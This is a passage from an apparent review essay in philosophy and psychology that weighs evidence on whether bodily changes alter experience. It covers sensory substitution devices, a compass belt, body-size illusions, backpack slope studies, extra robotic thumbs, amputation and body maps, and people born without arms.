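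White and colleagues tested 25 people blind from birth, five who had lost their sight later in childhood, and more than 50 sighted people. When the camera was still and nobody corrected their answers, people did no better than chance at telling a circle, a square and a triangle apart, even after 60 trials. With correction, they were right 60 per cent of the time after 54 trials. When they could also sweep the camera over the shapes, they made no mistakes by the third block of 18 trials and answered within a second.

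Seven people blind from birth, each with more than 40 hours of practice, learned to identify about 25 things, including a telephone and a stuffed animal. A new object could take 15 minutes to identify at first, but often took less than 10 seconds by the fifth attempt. They could also describe how several objects were arranged on a table, even when one partly hid another. The camera looked down at the table from a slight angle, so objects farther away produced vibrations higher up the back.

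One experienced user, a psychologist blind from birth, had taught students for years that things look bigger as they come closer. He was surprised when he first felt this happen, as someone moved an object towards the camera.

### On the back or out in the room

In both reports, users came to experience objects as being in front of the camera and not on their backs. White and colleagues found that people described objects in front of them when they moved the camera themselves, but feelings on their backs when it stayed still. Bach-y-Rita later reported that people felt only vibrations when somebody else moved the camera, which puts them in much the same position as the kitten in the gondola.

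White and colleagues suggested that people experience stimulation as coming from a stable outside world if, and only if, it changes in step with their own movements of the sensor. Their results support a weaker version of this claim. Experienced blind users could tell whether stripes were vertical or horizontal with hardly any camera movement. They and a sighted comparison group, who looked at the same 400 points on a screen, made one mistake between them in 480 judgements. To judge which edge of a tilted checkerboard was farther away, the blind users all scanned with the camera, and they were right 83 per cent of the time, against 97 per cent for the sighted group. But some sighted people who felt a pair of rods turning on a turntable spontaneously described them as moving in depth, although the turntable was producing the motion. A person's own movement may therefore matter more for where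 things seem to be than for seeing their shape or depth.

The evidence about where objects seem to be comes mostly from users' own reports, and Deroy and Auvray think it needs further testing. They point out that philosophers have relied heavily on a single report by G. Guarniero, a philosophy student, who wrote that the vibrations soon stopped feeling as if they were on his back. But he also wrote that objects had no depth and "existed in an ordered two dimensional space". White and colleagues mention behaviour that is harder to dismiss. Some users ducked when a turn of the zoom lever suddenly enlarged the pattern on their backs.

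### The brain area or the pattern of action

Susan Hurley and Noë used cases like this to ask what determines the character of an experience. In their 2003 paper *Neural Plasticity and Consciousness*, they consider what happens when an area of the cortex, the brain's outer layer, starts to receive input from an unusual source. The experience may keep the character that activity in that area normally has, which they call cortical dominance, or it may take on the character of the new source, which they call cortical deference.

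Phantom limbs are their example of dominance. After an arm is amputated, the area of cortex that used to respond to touches on it no longer receives signals from it. Signals from the face, which normally go to a neighbouring area, seem to spread into the vacant one. When an experimenter strokes their face, many amputees feel a touch on the missing arm too. The arm area still produces the feeling of a touch on the arm, although the signals now come from the face.

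Braille readers who have been blind from early life are an example of deference. Their visual cortex is active when they read with their fingers. When researchers disrupted it with magnetic pulses, the readers made mistakes and felt missing, extra or nonsensical dots. In sighted people, the same pulses interfere with seeing but not with touch. The visual cortex therefore seems to contribute to feelings of touch in the blind readers.

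Hurley and Noë consider two simple explanations of the difference between deference and dominance. The first is that deference happens when input crosses from one sense to another, as it does in the Braille readers but not in the amputees. However, some people see colours when they hear words, and a colour area of their visual cortex responds, which looks like dominance across two senses. The second is that deference happens when the change comes early in life. People who lost their sight at 14 or 15 showed no activity in the visual cortex when they read Braille, and pulses there did not disturb their reading. Hurley and Noë answer that these people do not test the explanation, because touch signals never reached their visual cortex. They add that even if timing matters, its effect would still need explaining.

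Hurley and Noë argue that an area defers to its new input when that input becomes part of a pattern of movement and stimulation that the person can explore and master. A Braille reader's finger movements change what the finger feels in regular ways. The amputee sits still while someone else strokes their face, so the input from the face does not depend on anything the amputee does, and the amputee still feels the touch on the missing arm. Hurley and Noë predict that if amputees stroked their own faces while watching in a mirror, they would stop feeling the touch on the missing arm.

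Hurley and Noë's explanation has the merit of making a prediction, but the prediction seems doubtful. Amputees wash, shave and scratch their own faces every day, often in front of a mirror. If this kind of activity were enough, the feeling should usually have gone before an experimenter tested for it. Hurley and Noë also admit that they have no worked-out account of people who see colours when they hear words.

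Hurley and Noë treat the vibrating chair as a related case. The signals from the skin go to the same area of cortex as before, but the user's experience comes to resemble vision. They argue that the resemblance comes from the laws that vision and the device share. When the user turns to the left, objects swing to the right, and when the user approaches an object, it takes up more of the view. One object can also hide another, which has no counterpart in ordinary touch. They grant that the user may still feel the vibrations on the back when attending to them.

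An experiment by Ron Kupers and colleagues complicates this. Deroy and Auvray report that Kupers's team stimulated people's visual cortex with magnetic pulses before and after training with the Tongue Display Unit. Before training, nobody felt anything on the tongue. Afterwards, three of eight early-blind people and one of five late-blind people did. The late-blind person's response is slight evidence that deference does not require an early change. But all four felt touch, and if training had given them something like vision, one might have expected at least some of them to report a visual experience.

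*Do Sensory Substitution Devices Extend the Conscious Mind?* describes Hurley and Noë's bolder hypothesis that the machinery of consciousness consists of brain activity coupled to a body that interacts with its environment. The evidence from rerouted signals does not establish this. Hurley and Noë accept that any difference in experience comes with a difference in the brain, and that rerouting can change how single cells respond. When ferrets' optic nerves were surgically rerouted to the auditory cortex, some cells there came to respond to the orientation of lines, as cells in the visual cortex do. So these cases, like the paralysed volunteers' reports, fit the view that movement only trains the brain.

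### Reading the device

Deroy and Auvray doubt that users of these devices perceive in the ordinary sense. They compare the users to people who have learned to read. Letters give a child a second way to reach meanings the child can already understand by ear, but they don't give the child a new kind of hearing. Deroy and Auvray argue that the user of a device similarly learns a code that leads to objects and places already familiar through other senses.

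Part of the evidence comes from how people perform and learn with sensory substitution devices. Users are slower and less accurate than people who see, hear or touch in the ordinary way, and nobody had shown that they could follow several objects at once. Their learning also depends on concepts. After training on some kinds of object, they recognise new examples of those kinds faster than objects of other kinds.

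People who use sensory substitution devices don't clearly describe the experience as seeing. Auvray and colleagues had blindfolded sighted people use the vOICe, a device that turns pictures into sound by scanning them from left to right, with higher pitch for higher positions and greater loudness for brighter points. Many participants found the experience more like seeing when they had to locate something and more like hearing when they had to identify it. Some compared it to having sonar.

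The comparison with reading fits the vOICe better than it fits the vibrating chair, as Deroy and Auvray acknowledge. The vOICe uses a largely arbitrary code, whereas with the chair a round object makes a round patch on the skin. Poor performance is not a strong argument either, since a person with very blurred eyesight still sees. The blind psychologist is also hard to describe as a reader. He already knew that things look bigger as they come closer, which is the sort of prior knowledge the theory says a user needs, but he still felt that he had learned something, which seems to have been what the change is like.

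### A belt that signals north

Sensory substitution gives people information that sighted people already have. A more direct test of the sensorimotor theory is to supply information that no human sense provides. Saskia Nagel and colleagues did this in *Beyond sensory substitution* (2005) with a belt that vibrates on whichever side of the waist faces magnetic north. When the wearer turns to the right, the vibration moves to the left by the same angle. Udo Wächter, a computer administrator and early wearer, wore the belt every day for six weeks in 2004. In Graphic Online's *Mixed Feelings*, he recalls that it felt slightly strange at first but was great on a bicycle.

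*Learning New Sensorimotor Contingencies* (König, Schumann and colleagues, 2016) is the most thorough study so far of what happens to the wearer. Nine people wore a belt with 30 vibrators during all their waking hours for seven weeks and spent about an hour and a half a day navigating outdoors. Five others did the same training without a belt.

*The experience of new sensorimotor contingencies by sensory augmentation* (Kaspar, Koenig and colleagues, 2014) analyses participants' descriptions of their experience. None of the nine wearers came to feel the magnetic field itself, but eight reported a new sense of space, and none of the controls did. In the sixth week, one wearer said that space was "getting wider and deeper" and now extended to landmarks out of sight.

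The behavioural results are less impressive. König and colleagues led participants along winding paths and asked them to walk straight back to the start. The belt's signal seemed to make both groups worse before the training and to help the trained group afterwards, but none of these differences was large enough to rule out chance. Brain scans showed changes over the seven weeks, but these did not differ reliably between wearers and controls. On the first night of training, the wearers had more REM sleep, which helps people retain new skills. But another sleep measure, which the researchers had expected to rise with learning, fell.

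The wearers' weekly ratings of their sense of space rose by 0.11 points a week on a five-point scale, or about two-thirds of a point between the first week and the seventh, while the controls' ratings stayed flat. The wearers also agreed more strongly over time that they consciously concentrated on the belt to use its information, the opposite of what one would expect if the signal were turning into a direct sense of direction. Two wearers, however, said they had begun to use the signal without thinking about it. The steepest rise was in a group of answers that included both "I perceive the transmitted information as vibration" and a statement that the wearer perceived it as something else. That rise is hard to interpret unless the researchers reversed the scoring of one of these statements.

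Expectation may also have shaped the reports. The researchers chose highly motivated people who were good at introspection, and the wearers knew the device was supposed to change how they perceived space. A better comparison group would have worn a belt whose vibrations were unrelated to north. Still, eight out of nine is a high proportion, and a seven-week diary is better evidence than an answer to a single question.

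Later belt studies mostly concern navigation. In *Improved Spatial Knowledge Acquisition through Sensory Augmentation* (2023), a belt with 16 vibrators signalled north in a virtual environment, and wearers learned the layout better. An ordinary compass might have had the same effect, so we can conclude little about experience from this result. *Impact of a Vibrotactile Belt on Emotionally Challenging Everyday Situations* (2021) describes earlier tests with two blind people, one of them blind from birth. Both found their way more easily with the belt and felt safer taking a short cut across an open space.

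The best evidence that a compass signal can affect perception, and not only what people infer, comes from a different device, described in *Sensory augmentation* (Schumann and O'Regan, 2017). It played a sound that seemed to come from a distant source to the north and shifted as a real distant sound would when listeners turned their heads. The researchers then made the sound shift too much or too little for each turn. After brief training, people felt that they had turned farther, or less far, than they had, even with the sound switched off, when they could not have been decoding the signal. The training changed their existing sense of rotation, so the experiment does not show that they gained a new sense.

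### Different skin, the same room

These devices are awkward evidence for the claim that small changes in the body change experience, because the theory that draws on them most also predicts that people with different bodies can have similar experiences. The skin of the back has no lens, no cones and very poor resolution. Yet if Hurley and Noë are right, someone using a vibrating chair can come to experience a telephone as standing behind a cup, because the pattern of movement and stimulation is enough like that of vision. The experience would still differ from sight, since the chair conveys no colour and hardly any detail, but these differences are large and the dispute is about small ones.

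White and colleagues also came across a small difference by accident. They had mounted the vibrators in four blocks, which left the two middle columns at least twice as far apart as the others. When a stripe moved steadily across the camera's view, the vibration jumped across this gap in the middle of the back, but the stripe seemed to everyone to move smoothly. Turning off half the vibrators also made surprisingly little difference to how well people detected small details. Later research suggests that people can transfer what they have learned with such devices to another part of the body. These changes to the surface that receives the stimulation are much like changes in the layout of a retina, and they seem to have little effect on perception.

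The belt is better evidence for the claim. It leaves the eyes, ears and limbs unchanged and adds only the direction of north, which the wearer could not sense before. If the diaries are accurate, wearing it changed how eight people experienced the space around them. But the change took weeks of practice with the signal, so the extra stimulation alone was not enough. It also came from a belt that anyone can put on. Two people with identical bodies could therefore differ in this way if only one had worn the belt for seven weeks, and people with rather different bodies could gain the same sense of direction.

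## Changes in body size, strength and limbs

Other researchers have changed how big people feel, how much weight they carry or how many limbs they have, rather than adding a new signal as the compass belt does. Such a change can affect how the world looks to people, what they say about it and what they can do. The small-changes claim is about how the world looks, but researchers can observe only what people say and do, so each study has to rule out other reasons why people's answers might have changed.

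### Living in a doll's body

*Being Barbie* (van der Hoort, Guterstam and Ehrsson, 2011) reports ten experiments, with 198 people, on whether the size of a person's body affects how big other things look. Because the researchers could not change the size of participants' real bodies, they used an illusion. Each participant lay on a bed wearing a headset with a screen for each eye. The screens showed images from two cameras pointed down along an artificial body, so participants saw its legs in place of their own. An experimenter stroked the participant's real leg and the same place on the artificial leg at the same time. Participants tended to feel the touch on the leg they saw, and to feel that the artificial body was theirs.

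The main artificial bodies were 80 cm, 180 cm and 400 cm tall. In the control condition, the experimenter stroked the real and the artificial body alternately and in different places, which weakens the illusion. Participants saw the same body, room and objects in both conditions, so any difference between the two should come from feeling that the body was their own.

Questionnaires confirmed that the illusion worked for the small and the large body. As a further check, the experimenter cut the artificial body's belly with a knife and measured the participants' skin conductance, which rises with sweating. Conductance rose more after simultaneous strokes than after alternating ones. This evidence is weaker than the questionnaire evidence, because the analysis left out 12 of the 30 people in the small-body test and 9 of the 25 in the large-body test. The small-body result would also narrowly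 miss the usual threshold for significance in a two-sided test.

To measure how big things looked, the researchers lowered cubes 10, 20 or 40 cm wide into view, always at the same distance, and asked participants to show each cube's width with their hands. Compared with their settings for the normal-sized body, all 14 participants in the analysis held their hands farther apart when the small body felt like theirs and closer together when the large one did. (The paper does not give this count, but its test statistic is the largest that 14 people can produce.)

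That comparison does not show that the felt body matters, because the doll's legs were in view and a cube looks big beside them. So the researchers asked 20 more people to do the task after both simultaneous and alternating strokes. Body size affected their settings more after simultaneous strokes, and the average difference was large, at 0.94 of the standard deviation of the individual participants' differences. In *Body ownership affects visual perception of object size* (2014), Van der Hoort and Ehrsson hid the artificial body while the test objects were in view and still found the effect. They found it again in *Illusions of having small or large invisible bodies influence visual perception* (2016), where participants felt that they had a small or large invisible body.

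Perceived distances also changed. In one experiment, 25 people estimated the distance to a cube 4, 8 or 16 m away. In another, 28 people saw a cube 8 m away and then walked with their eyes closed to where they thought it was. The test statistic implies that 27 of the 28 walked farther after the small-body illusion than after the large-body one. The part of the effect that came from feeling that the body was their own varied more from person to person. On a scale where 0 means no consistent tendency and 1 means that everyone differed in the predicted direction, it was about 0.5 in both experiments.

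Participants might have guessed that a small body was supposed to make things look big, and answered accordingly. In *Does who I am and what I feel determine what I see*, MacIntyre, Braithwaite and colleagues (2022) reviewed 68 experiments on the body and the perception of distance and slope, including these two on distance. They rated all of them at high risk of bias and warned that people who go through several conditions can often work out the hypothesis. But guessing cannot easily explain why the two kinds of stroking had different effects. Participants would also have had to guess that alternating strokes were meant to weaken the effect, and adjust their hands to match.

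Nine participants felt that they had the body of a 30 cm Barbie doll, and a pencil and the experimenter's finger looked gigantic to them. Most did not realise that the doll was tiny and felt that they were in a giant world. Together, the experiments are fairly good evidence that the felt size of the body changes how big things look, not just what people say about them.

These experiments are weaker evidence that small changes in the body change experience, since the small body was less than half normal height and the large one more than twice. Smaller alterations have given mixed results. Linkenauger, Leyrer and colleagues (2013), in *Welcome to Wonderland*, changed the size of people's hands in virtual reality and found that their estimates of the size of virtual objects also changed. However, MacIntyre and colleagues pooled two experiments and found that padded gloves made no difference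 to how wide a gap looked, although nobody checked whether the gloves made the wearers' hands feel bigger.

The participants also spent only minutes in the illusion and could compare it with a lifetime in another body, like people who have just put on new glasses. Whether a table looks bigger to a 160 cm tall adult than to a 180 cm tall one is a separate question. Both learned how long a centimetre is while living in their own bodies, so they would probably give the same estimate of the table's width whether or not it looked the same to them.

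### Hills and heavy backpacks

In 1999, the psychologists Mukul Bhalla and Dennis Proffitt reported that wearing a heavy backpack, a relatively small change to the body, changes how steep hills look. They asked people to put on a heavy backpack and estimate its weight, then keep it on while judging the slope of a hill. People wearing the pack gave higher estimates than people without one for a 5-degree hill, but not for a 31-degree hill. In studies like this one, the pack weighs about a fifth of the wearer's body weight, or 14 kg for someone who weighs 70 kg.

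Proffitt proposes that people see the world in terms of the effort it would take to act in it. A hill that would take more energy to climb looks steeper, which discourages a tired or burdened person from climbing it. If he is right, everyday differences in strength, fitness and tiredness change how people experience the world.

The psychologist Frank Durgin suspected that the participants had worked out what the backpack was for. In *Who Is Being Deceived?* (2009), Durgin, Baird and colleagues told some participants that the pack held equipment for recording the electrical activity of their muscles. Their slope estimates did not differ from those of people without a pack. The highest estimates came from participants who heard no such story, guessed that the pack was meant to affect how they saw the slope, and said that it had. In *Counterpoint* (2017), Durgin points out that these people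 had seen the slope only while wearing the pack, so they could not have known whether it had changed anything. He takes their answer as an indirect admission that they had gone along with the experiment.

Estimates of distance followed the same pattern. In *Demand Characteristics, Not Effort*, Russell and Durgin (2008) described a backpack experiment to 14 students, nine of whom guessed its hypothesis. In an experiment with 68 people, a heavy pack made no difference to estimates when the researchers described it as part of the virtual-reality equipment. Without that explanation, only the women's estimates rose, as Russell and Durgin had predicted from an earlier outdoor study with a male experimenter. Differences in people's willingness to please the experimenter explain this result better than differences in the energy they needed to walk.

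MacIntyre and colleagues found that people in the sugar experiments who had just had glucose tended to judge distances as shorter and shallow hills as less steep than people who had had a sugar-free sweetener. They considered these experiments better controlled than most, because participants could not easily tell which drink they had been given. Durgin cites in reply a 2013 study by Dennis Shaffer and colleagues, in which hungry participants had a sugar-free sweet drink. A quarter guessed that sugar was supposed to affect their estimates, and most wrongly assumed that the drink contained some. Those who made both assumptions gave lower estimates of the hill's steepness than everyone else, although on Proffitt's theory their low blood sugar should have made it look steeper.

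This is good evidence that beliefs can change estimates of slope. But participants who guessed the hypothesis and had actually been given sugar did not lower their estimates, as they should have if the belief were enough. Durgin suggests that low blood sugar makes people more cooperative. That would also explain why hungry people give higher estimates in studies where they wear a backpack, but it is an extra assumption.

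### Seeing a slope or judging it

The dispute over backpacks became part of a wider one about whether thoughts, wishes and abilities affect what people see. Firestone and Scholl (2016) distinguish seeing from thinking and call visual experiences "percepts". They argue that studies claiming such effects tend to fall into at least one of six pitfalls, such as mistaking a change in judgement for a change in perception, or allowing participants to guess what the experimenter expects. Collier and Lawson (2018) explain in *Getting a grasp on action-specific scaling* that Firestone and Scholl do not count an effect as a real influence on perception if any of the pitfalls could account for it.

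This demanding standard is easier to apply to the backpack experiments than to the doll illusion. The illusion depends on combining touch with sight, which is not obviously a case of thinking influencing seeing, and people saw the same picture in the conditions that were compared.

Chaz Firestone had already argued, in *How "Paternalistic" Is Spatial Perception?* (2013), that wearing a backpack does not and could not make hills look steeper. One reason to agree is that hikers can look at a hill while they put on their packs, and they do not report seeing it become steeper.

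Proffitt answered in *An Embodied Approach to Perception* (2013). He points out that the eye receives angles, which the visual system has to convert into sizes and distances using some unit of measurement. He proposes that the units come from the body, so that people scale a strawberry by the size of their hand and a meadow by how much walking it would take to cross. This is a serious argument, but it explains the doll illusion much better than the backpack effect. The illusion changes the felt size of the body that people measure with, whereas a heavy pack changes only the effort of walking, not the size of the hand or the height of the eye.

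In *The myth of pure perception* (2016), a reply to Firestone and Scholl, Clore and Proffitt deny that any perception is untouched by cognition, and say that several laboratories have produced results that avoid all six pitfalls. The psychologist Simone Schnall argues in *Social and Contextual Constraints on Embodied Perception* (2017) that people are bad at reporting what influenced their judgements, and that an influence often stops working once people notice it and make allowances for it. On her view, it is no surprise that the backpack effect disappears in some experiments.

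Durgin replies that Schnall has the experiments backwards. People usually wear backpacks to carry things, so telling participants that the pack holds equipment makes it seem normal, while asking them to wear it for no clear reason draws attention to it. He adds that if nobody can separate perception from judgement, the theory is no longer a surprising claim about how hills look. Durgin's argument seems stronger. Schnall can explain why an effect might vanish when people notice its cause, but Durgin's cover stories should make the pack less noticeable.

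Durgin and Proffitt also disagree about a measure that Proffitt's group used alongside spoken estimates. Participants tilted a board with one hand to match the slope, and their settings were much closer to the true slope than their spoken estimates were. Proffitt took this as evidence that what people consciously see can differ from what guides their actions. Durgin, Hajnal and colleagues, in *Palm Boards Are Not Action Measures*, found that the board gives low readings because wrists bend only so far, and that small changes in the board's height change the readings a lot. *Explicit and motoric dependent measures*, the reply from Proffitt's side, objects that spoken estimates and board settings also differ in one of Durgin's own experiments. The dispute matters to enactivists because, if a backpack made a hill look steeper while the hand responded to the slope as before, what people saw would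 have changed without a matching change in what they did.

Later replications have mostly failed to find the backpack effect. In *Manipulation of expended effort and intent does not affect estimates of slant*, Shaffer, Greer and Schaffer (2019) asked 122 people to judge the slant of a 6.1-degree hill and found no effect. *Task Construal Influences Estimations of the Environment* (2021) describes a series of distance experiments in which the pack had no effect when participants were given a cover story. In the last experiment, 20 people received no explanation for the pack, and all of them guessed the hypothesis. MacIntyre and colleagues report an effect of 0.32 standard deviations in that experiment, with longer estimates for the heavy pack, and 0.01 in the one before it, which had a cover story. They call the two protocols identical, but participants walked to the target only in the earlier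 experiment, so the cover story was not the only difference.

MacIntyre and colleagues pooled the studies of loads and found that people carrying extra weight gave longer verbal estimates of distance but did not walk any farther with their eyes closed. The doll illusion changed both the verbal estimates and the distance people walked.

Differences in people's real bodies have been harder to study. Bhalla and Proffitt also reported that hills looked steeper to less fit people, but *Do Individual Differences and Aging Effects in the Estimation of Geographical Slant* (2016) objects that their study confounded fitness with sex. A better design is to follow the same people as their bodies change. Guy Taylor-Covill and Frank Eves used a scanner to measure the body fat of 52 people and asked them to judge how steep some staircases were. They retested 35 of them an average of 407 days later. As people's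 body fat fell, their spoken estimates of steepness fell too, but the slopes they set by hand did not. This is the most direct test of a modest change in a real body, and it gives the small-changes claim some support. However, people who have lost weight know it, and may expect stairs to seem easier.

### An extra thumb

Adding a limb is a more visible change. The Third Thumb, by the designer Dani Clode, is a robotic finger that straps to the right hand next to the little finger. *Intrinsic somatosensory feedback supports motor control and learning* (2022) describes its controls, a pressure sensor under each of the wearer's big toes. Pressing with the left toe swings the thumb sideways, pressing with the right toe bends it, and pressing harder moves it farther. *Evaluating initial usability of a hand augmentation device* (2024) describes a week-long public exhibition where visitors tried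 a version with pads on the floor, so they could keep their shoes on.

In 2021, Paulina Kieliba, Tamar Makin and colleagues published the main study of people learning to use the extra thumb. Twenty people trained with it for five days and wore it at home for several hours a day. They learned to pick up several objects with one hand and to do other tasks that normally take two hands, and they came to feel more strongly that the thumb was part of their body. Ten others did the same training with a thumb that did not move.

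The researchers scanned the participants' brains before and after the training, while they moved their fingers one at a time without wearing the thumb. In most people, each finger produces its own pattern of activity in the part of the brain that deals with touch and movement. After the training, the patterns for the right-hand fingers were slightly more alike. When the researchers scanned some participants again about a week later, the change had largely faded.

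A different device, the Soft Sixth Finger, seems to affect the brain's control of the hand even sooner. In *Emerging of new bioartificial corticospinal motor synergies using a robotic additional thumb* (2021), healthy people wore it and imagined grasping objects. The researchers used magnetic pulses to trace the signals the brain sends to the hand and forearm muscles, and the pattern of these signals changed after a few minutes of training.

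These studies clearly show a change in what people can do. The brain changes are smaller and concern control of the hand. None of the researchers tested whether a cup or a bottle looked different to someone who could now hold it in a new way. A sensorimotor enactivist would expect a new way of handling things to make some difference to how they look, but a brain scan of people moving their fingers cannot confirm this.

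### After losing an arm

For decades, the usual view was that after someone loses an arm, signals from the face spread into the arm's part of the brain's map of the body. Hurley and Noë relied on this view. Most of the evidence for it came from comparing people who had lost an arm with people who had not. Schone, Maimon-Mor and colleagues (2025), in *Stable cortical body maps before and after arm amputation*, instead scanned the same people before and after surgery. Over seven years they found 18 people about to have an amputation, and only three completed the study.

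The researchers scanned all three people twice before the operation and again three and six months after it. One was scanned again after a year and a half, and another after five years. Each time, the participants tapped individual fingers on cue, pursed their lips and curled their toes. After the operation, they moved the fingers of their phantom hand, which all three felt vividly and could move at will. They were not just imagining this, since the muscles in what remained of the arm contracted, and the brain responded differently when they only imagined moving.

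The map of the hand hardly changed. At six months, the pattern of activity for each phantom finger had a correlation of 0.68 to 0.91 with the pattern for the real finger, within the normal range for 16 people with both arms scanned over a similar period. The researchers also trained a computer program on the earlier scans to identify which finger a person was moving, then tested it on the latest scans. It was right 90, 67 and 89 per cent of the time for the three participants, compared with 20 per cent for guessing among five fingers. The lowest score was for the person scanned after five years, who already had poor control of the hand before the operation.

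The lip area did not spread into the hand area either. Twenty-six other people, who had lost an arm an average of 23.5 years earlier, showed a similar pattern. In two of the three participants, the fingers were less distinct from one another at the last scan, which the researchers think may be due to the long gap between scans. With only three people, small changes would be hard to detect, but a large takeover of the hand area should have been obvious.

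This casts doubt on Hurley and Noë's explanation of why some amputees feel a touch on the missing arm when someone strokes their face. Schone and colleagues did not test this feeling, since they asked people to move their lips and did not stroke their faces. But the lips are part of the face, and the brain area for them had not spread. Other researchers have seen such spreading in children, so the result may hold only for people who lose a limb as adults.

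Amputation is one of the largest changes a body can undergo, and it took away most of what these people could do with the hand. Yet they still experienced moving its fingers, and the accompanying brain activity continued. Like the paralysed volunteers, they seem to have kept what they had learned while their bodies were intact, so here too the change in the body is a poor guide to how their experience has changed.

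The study also does not show that the rest of the world looked the same to the participants. The researchers asked them how vividly they felt each finger move, how much pain they were in and how hard they found everyday activities, but not whether a doorway, or a jar that takes two hands to open, looked any different. A stable map of the hand is compatible with either answer.

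## People born blind or without hands

The three people in the amputation study could still feel themselves moving their missing fingers, which they had used for most of their lives. People born without hands or sight have no such past, so they are a stricter test of what the body contributes. They also grow up talking to people whose bodies differ from theirs, so researchers can check whether both groups mean the same things by the same words. Shapiro's conceptualization thesis holds that the body limits which concepts an organism can have. If it is right, the two groups should mean different things, at least when they talk about what people born without hands or sight have never done or seen. *Embodied cognition* explains that the thesis covers the concepts people use to communicate as well as those they use to sort objects and reason about them.

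### Recognising what hands do

Giacomo Rizzolatti and colleagues proposed an influential theory that people recognise an action by silently imitating it. They did so after discovering mirror neurons, cells in a macaque's brain that fire both when the monkey does something and when it watches someone else do it. On this theory, the observer's brain translates the movements it sees into the commands that would produce them, and the observer understands the action by knowing what those commands are for. Someone who has never had arms has no commands for playing a guitar, so they should find it harder to tell that another person is playing one.

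In 2016 Gilles Vannuscorps and Alfonso Caramazza tested this with five people whose arms had been missing or severely shortened from birth. The five recognised mimed actions as well as people with typical arms did, and were as good at using small details of a movement to judge an actor's state of mind or the likely outcome of an action. In *Effector-specific motor simulation supplements core action recognition processes in adverse conditions* (2023), they added three more people and compared all eight with 27 people who had typical limbs.

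In the first test, viewers watched an actress mime 20 actions. They saw each action in 14 versions, the shortest a third of a second long and each of the others a sixth of a second longer than the one before, and after every version they said what they thought she was doing. The people born without typical arms needed to see no more of the movement than people who could have made it themselves. They usually recognized the action by the fourth or fifth version (a median of 4.3, against 4.7 for the others).

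The second test was harder, because viewers saw only 12 moving dots that marked the main joints of an actor's body. In 2016, three of the five people tested did badly on arm actions but the other two did not, and Vannuscorps and Caramazza concluded that vision alone could be enough even for this test. They changed their minds after testing the larger group. The seven people who had legs recognised a median of 10 out of 20 arm actions and 18 out of 20 leg actions, while people with typical limbs recognised 14 and 17. The eighth person, who had neither typical arms nor legs, did worse than people with typical limbs on both kinds of action. When an actor mimed the same arm actions in an ordinary video, both groups recognised nearly all of them.

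The group was small, with only eight people, and their bodies were rather different. One had working hands a few centimetres below the shoulders, and the last three took the tests over a video link. But a bad screen would have made leg actions harder to recognise too, so the gap between recognising arm and leg actions is probably real. Vannuscorps and Caramazza now think that people recognise familiar actions by sight and fall back on silent imitation when the image is too poor. Imitating a puzzling movement may help a viewer remember it while working out what it is.

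In *Motor control drives visual bodily judgements*, Maimon-Mor, Schone and colleagues (2020) gave people the demanding task of judging whether a pictured hand was a left or a right one. People born with one hand made more errors than people with two. Amputees, who had once had the missing hand, did not show this pattern, which again suggests that the difference depends on what a person has had the chance to learn.

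These differences are in perception and do not seem to affect what words mean. The people born without arms gave the mimed actions the same names as everyone else, which they could hardly have done if they meant something very different by "playing the guitar".

### Handing someone a pen

The best-known evidence that bodily movement plays a part in understanding language comes from an experiment that Arthur Glenberg and Michael Kaschak published in 2002. People judged whether sentences made sense, answering with a hand movement either towards the body or away from it. Some sentences described an action towards the reader, such as "Art handed you the pen", and others an action away from the reader. The 35 participants answered faster when the movement matched the direction in the sentence. The effect was 155 milliseconds, against an average response time of about 1,766, and it was 170 milliseconds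 in a second experiment. Glenberg and Kaschak proposed that readers understand the sentence partly by rehearsing the action. If so, a person who has never handed anything to anyone would have to understand such a sentence in some other way.

Morey, Kaschak and colleagues (2021), including Glenberg, repeated a version of the experiment in 18 laboratories in *A pre-registered, multi-lab non-replication of the action-sentence compatibility effect (ACE)*. This time people heard the sentences, and a coloured square showed them which way to move. Before collecting data, the team said that an effect below 50 milliseconds would be too small to support the theory. After exclusions, they had results from 1,278 people. The native English speakers took an average of 1,935 milliseconds to begin their answer, whether or not the directions matched. None of the laboratories found a reliable effect.

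Supporters of the embodied view have looked for a reason. *Embodied Processing at Six Linguistic Granularity Levels*, a consensus paper, points out that in almost every laboratory the results fell into two clusters, with some people faster when the directions matched and others slower. It attributes this to the complicated procedure, in which people had to decide on every trial whether to respond as well as which way to move. That is a fair reason to try a simpler design, but the theory predicted that matching would speed people up, not that it would help some and hinder others. *Sentence-based mental simulations* adds that even a real effect might come from the last few words, such as "to you", and not from rehearsing the whole event.

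Morey and colleagues warn against concluding too much from one failed method, because other evidence, such as brain scans, shows motor activity while people process language. Bradford Mahon and Caramazza accept that this activity occurs but deny that it is part of understanding. On their view, a person grasps the meaning first, and activity then spreads to the motor system. Similarly, a picture of an object automatically calls up the sound of its name, but nobody thinks the sound is part of recognising the object.

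This repeats the dispute over causal and constitutive dependence, except that here understanding would be the cause and bodily activity the effect. For familiar actions, two findings that Vannuscorps and Caramazza discuss favour Mahon and Caramazza. When people born without arms watch a hand action, areas of their brains that control the mouth and legs become active. They cannot be copying the hand's movements, so they have presumably recognised what the hand is doing and called up their own way of doing it. The second finding is that a patient, J.R., lost more and more of the ability to carry out actions over three years, as disease damaged the motor areas of the brain, but still recognised other people's actions as quickly and accurately as healthy people did. The animations made of dots are an exception, because a viewer's own experience of moving does seem to help there.

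### Left-handers and right-handers

The embodied side has better evidence from a much smaller bodily difference, handedness. In 2009 Daniel Casasanto reported that right-handers tend to associate good things with the right and left-handers with the left. In his first experiment, people read about a character who loved one kind of animal and hated another. They then drew the animals in boxes to the character's left and right, putting the good animal in the box that seemed better suited to good things. Similar preferences appeared when people answered aloud, and when they chose between two products or two job applicants described side by side. According to *Specific to Whose Body?*, children as young as five judge animals on their dominant side to be nicer and smarter.

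The usual explanation is that people like what comes easily. Right-handers handle things more fluently on the right, so they come to feel slightly better about that side. This would explain why left-handers prefer the left despite phrases that favor the right, such as "my right-hand man" and "two left feet".

Unlike the action-sentence effect, this effect held in a large replication. Yamada, Xue and colleagues (2024), in *Where the ‘bad’ and the ‘good’ go*, gave the Bob task to 2,222 people in 12 countries, 154 of them left-handed. Among left-handers, 58 per cent put the good animal on the left, compared with 39 per cent of right-handers. The odds of putting it on the right were 2.18 times as high for right-handers as for left-handers (95 per cent confidence interval 1.57 to 3.06).

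The effect is dependable but modest, since about four people in ten went against their own dominant side. Yamada and colleagues also infer that the association comes from individual experience and not from culture, but their figures don't fully support this. In India 77 per cent of right-handers put the good animal on the right, compared with 44 per cent in Iran. Handedness made a difference across the sample, but something else seems to vary from country to country.

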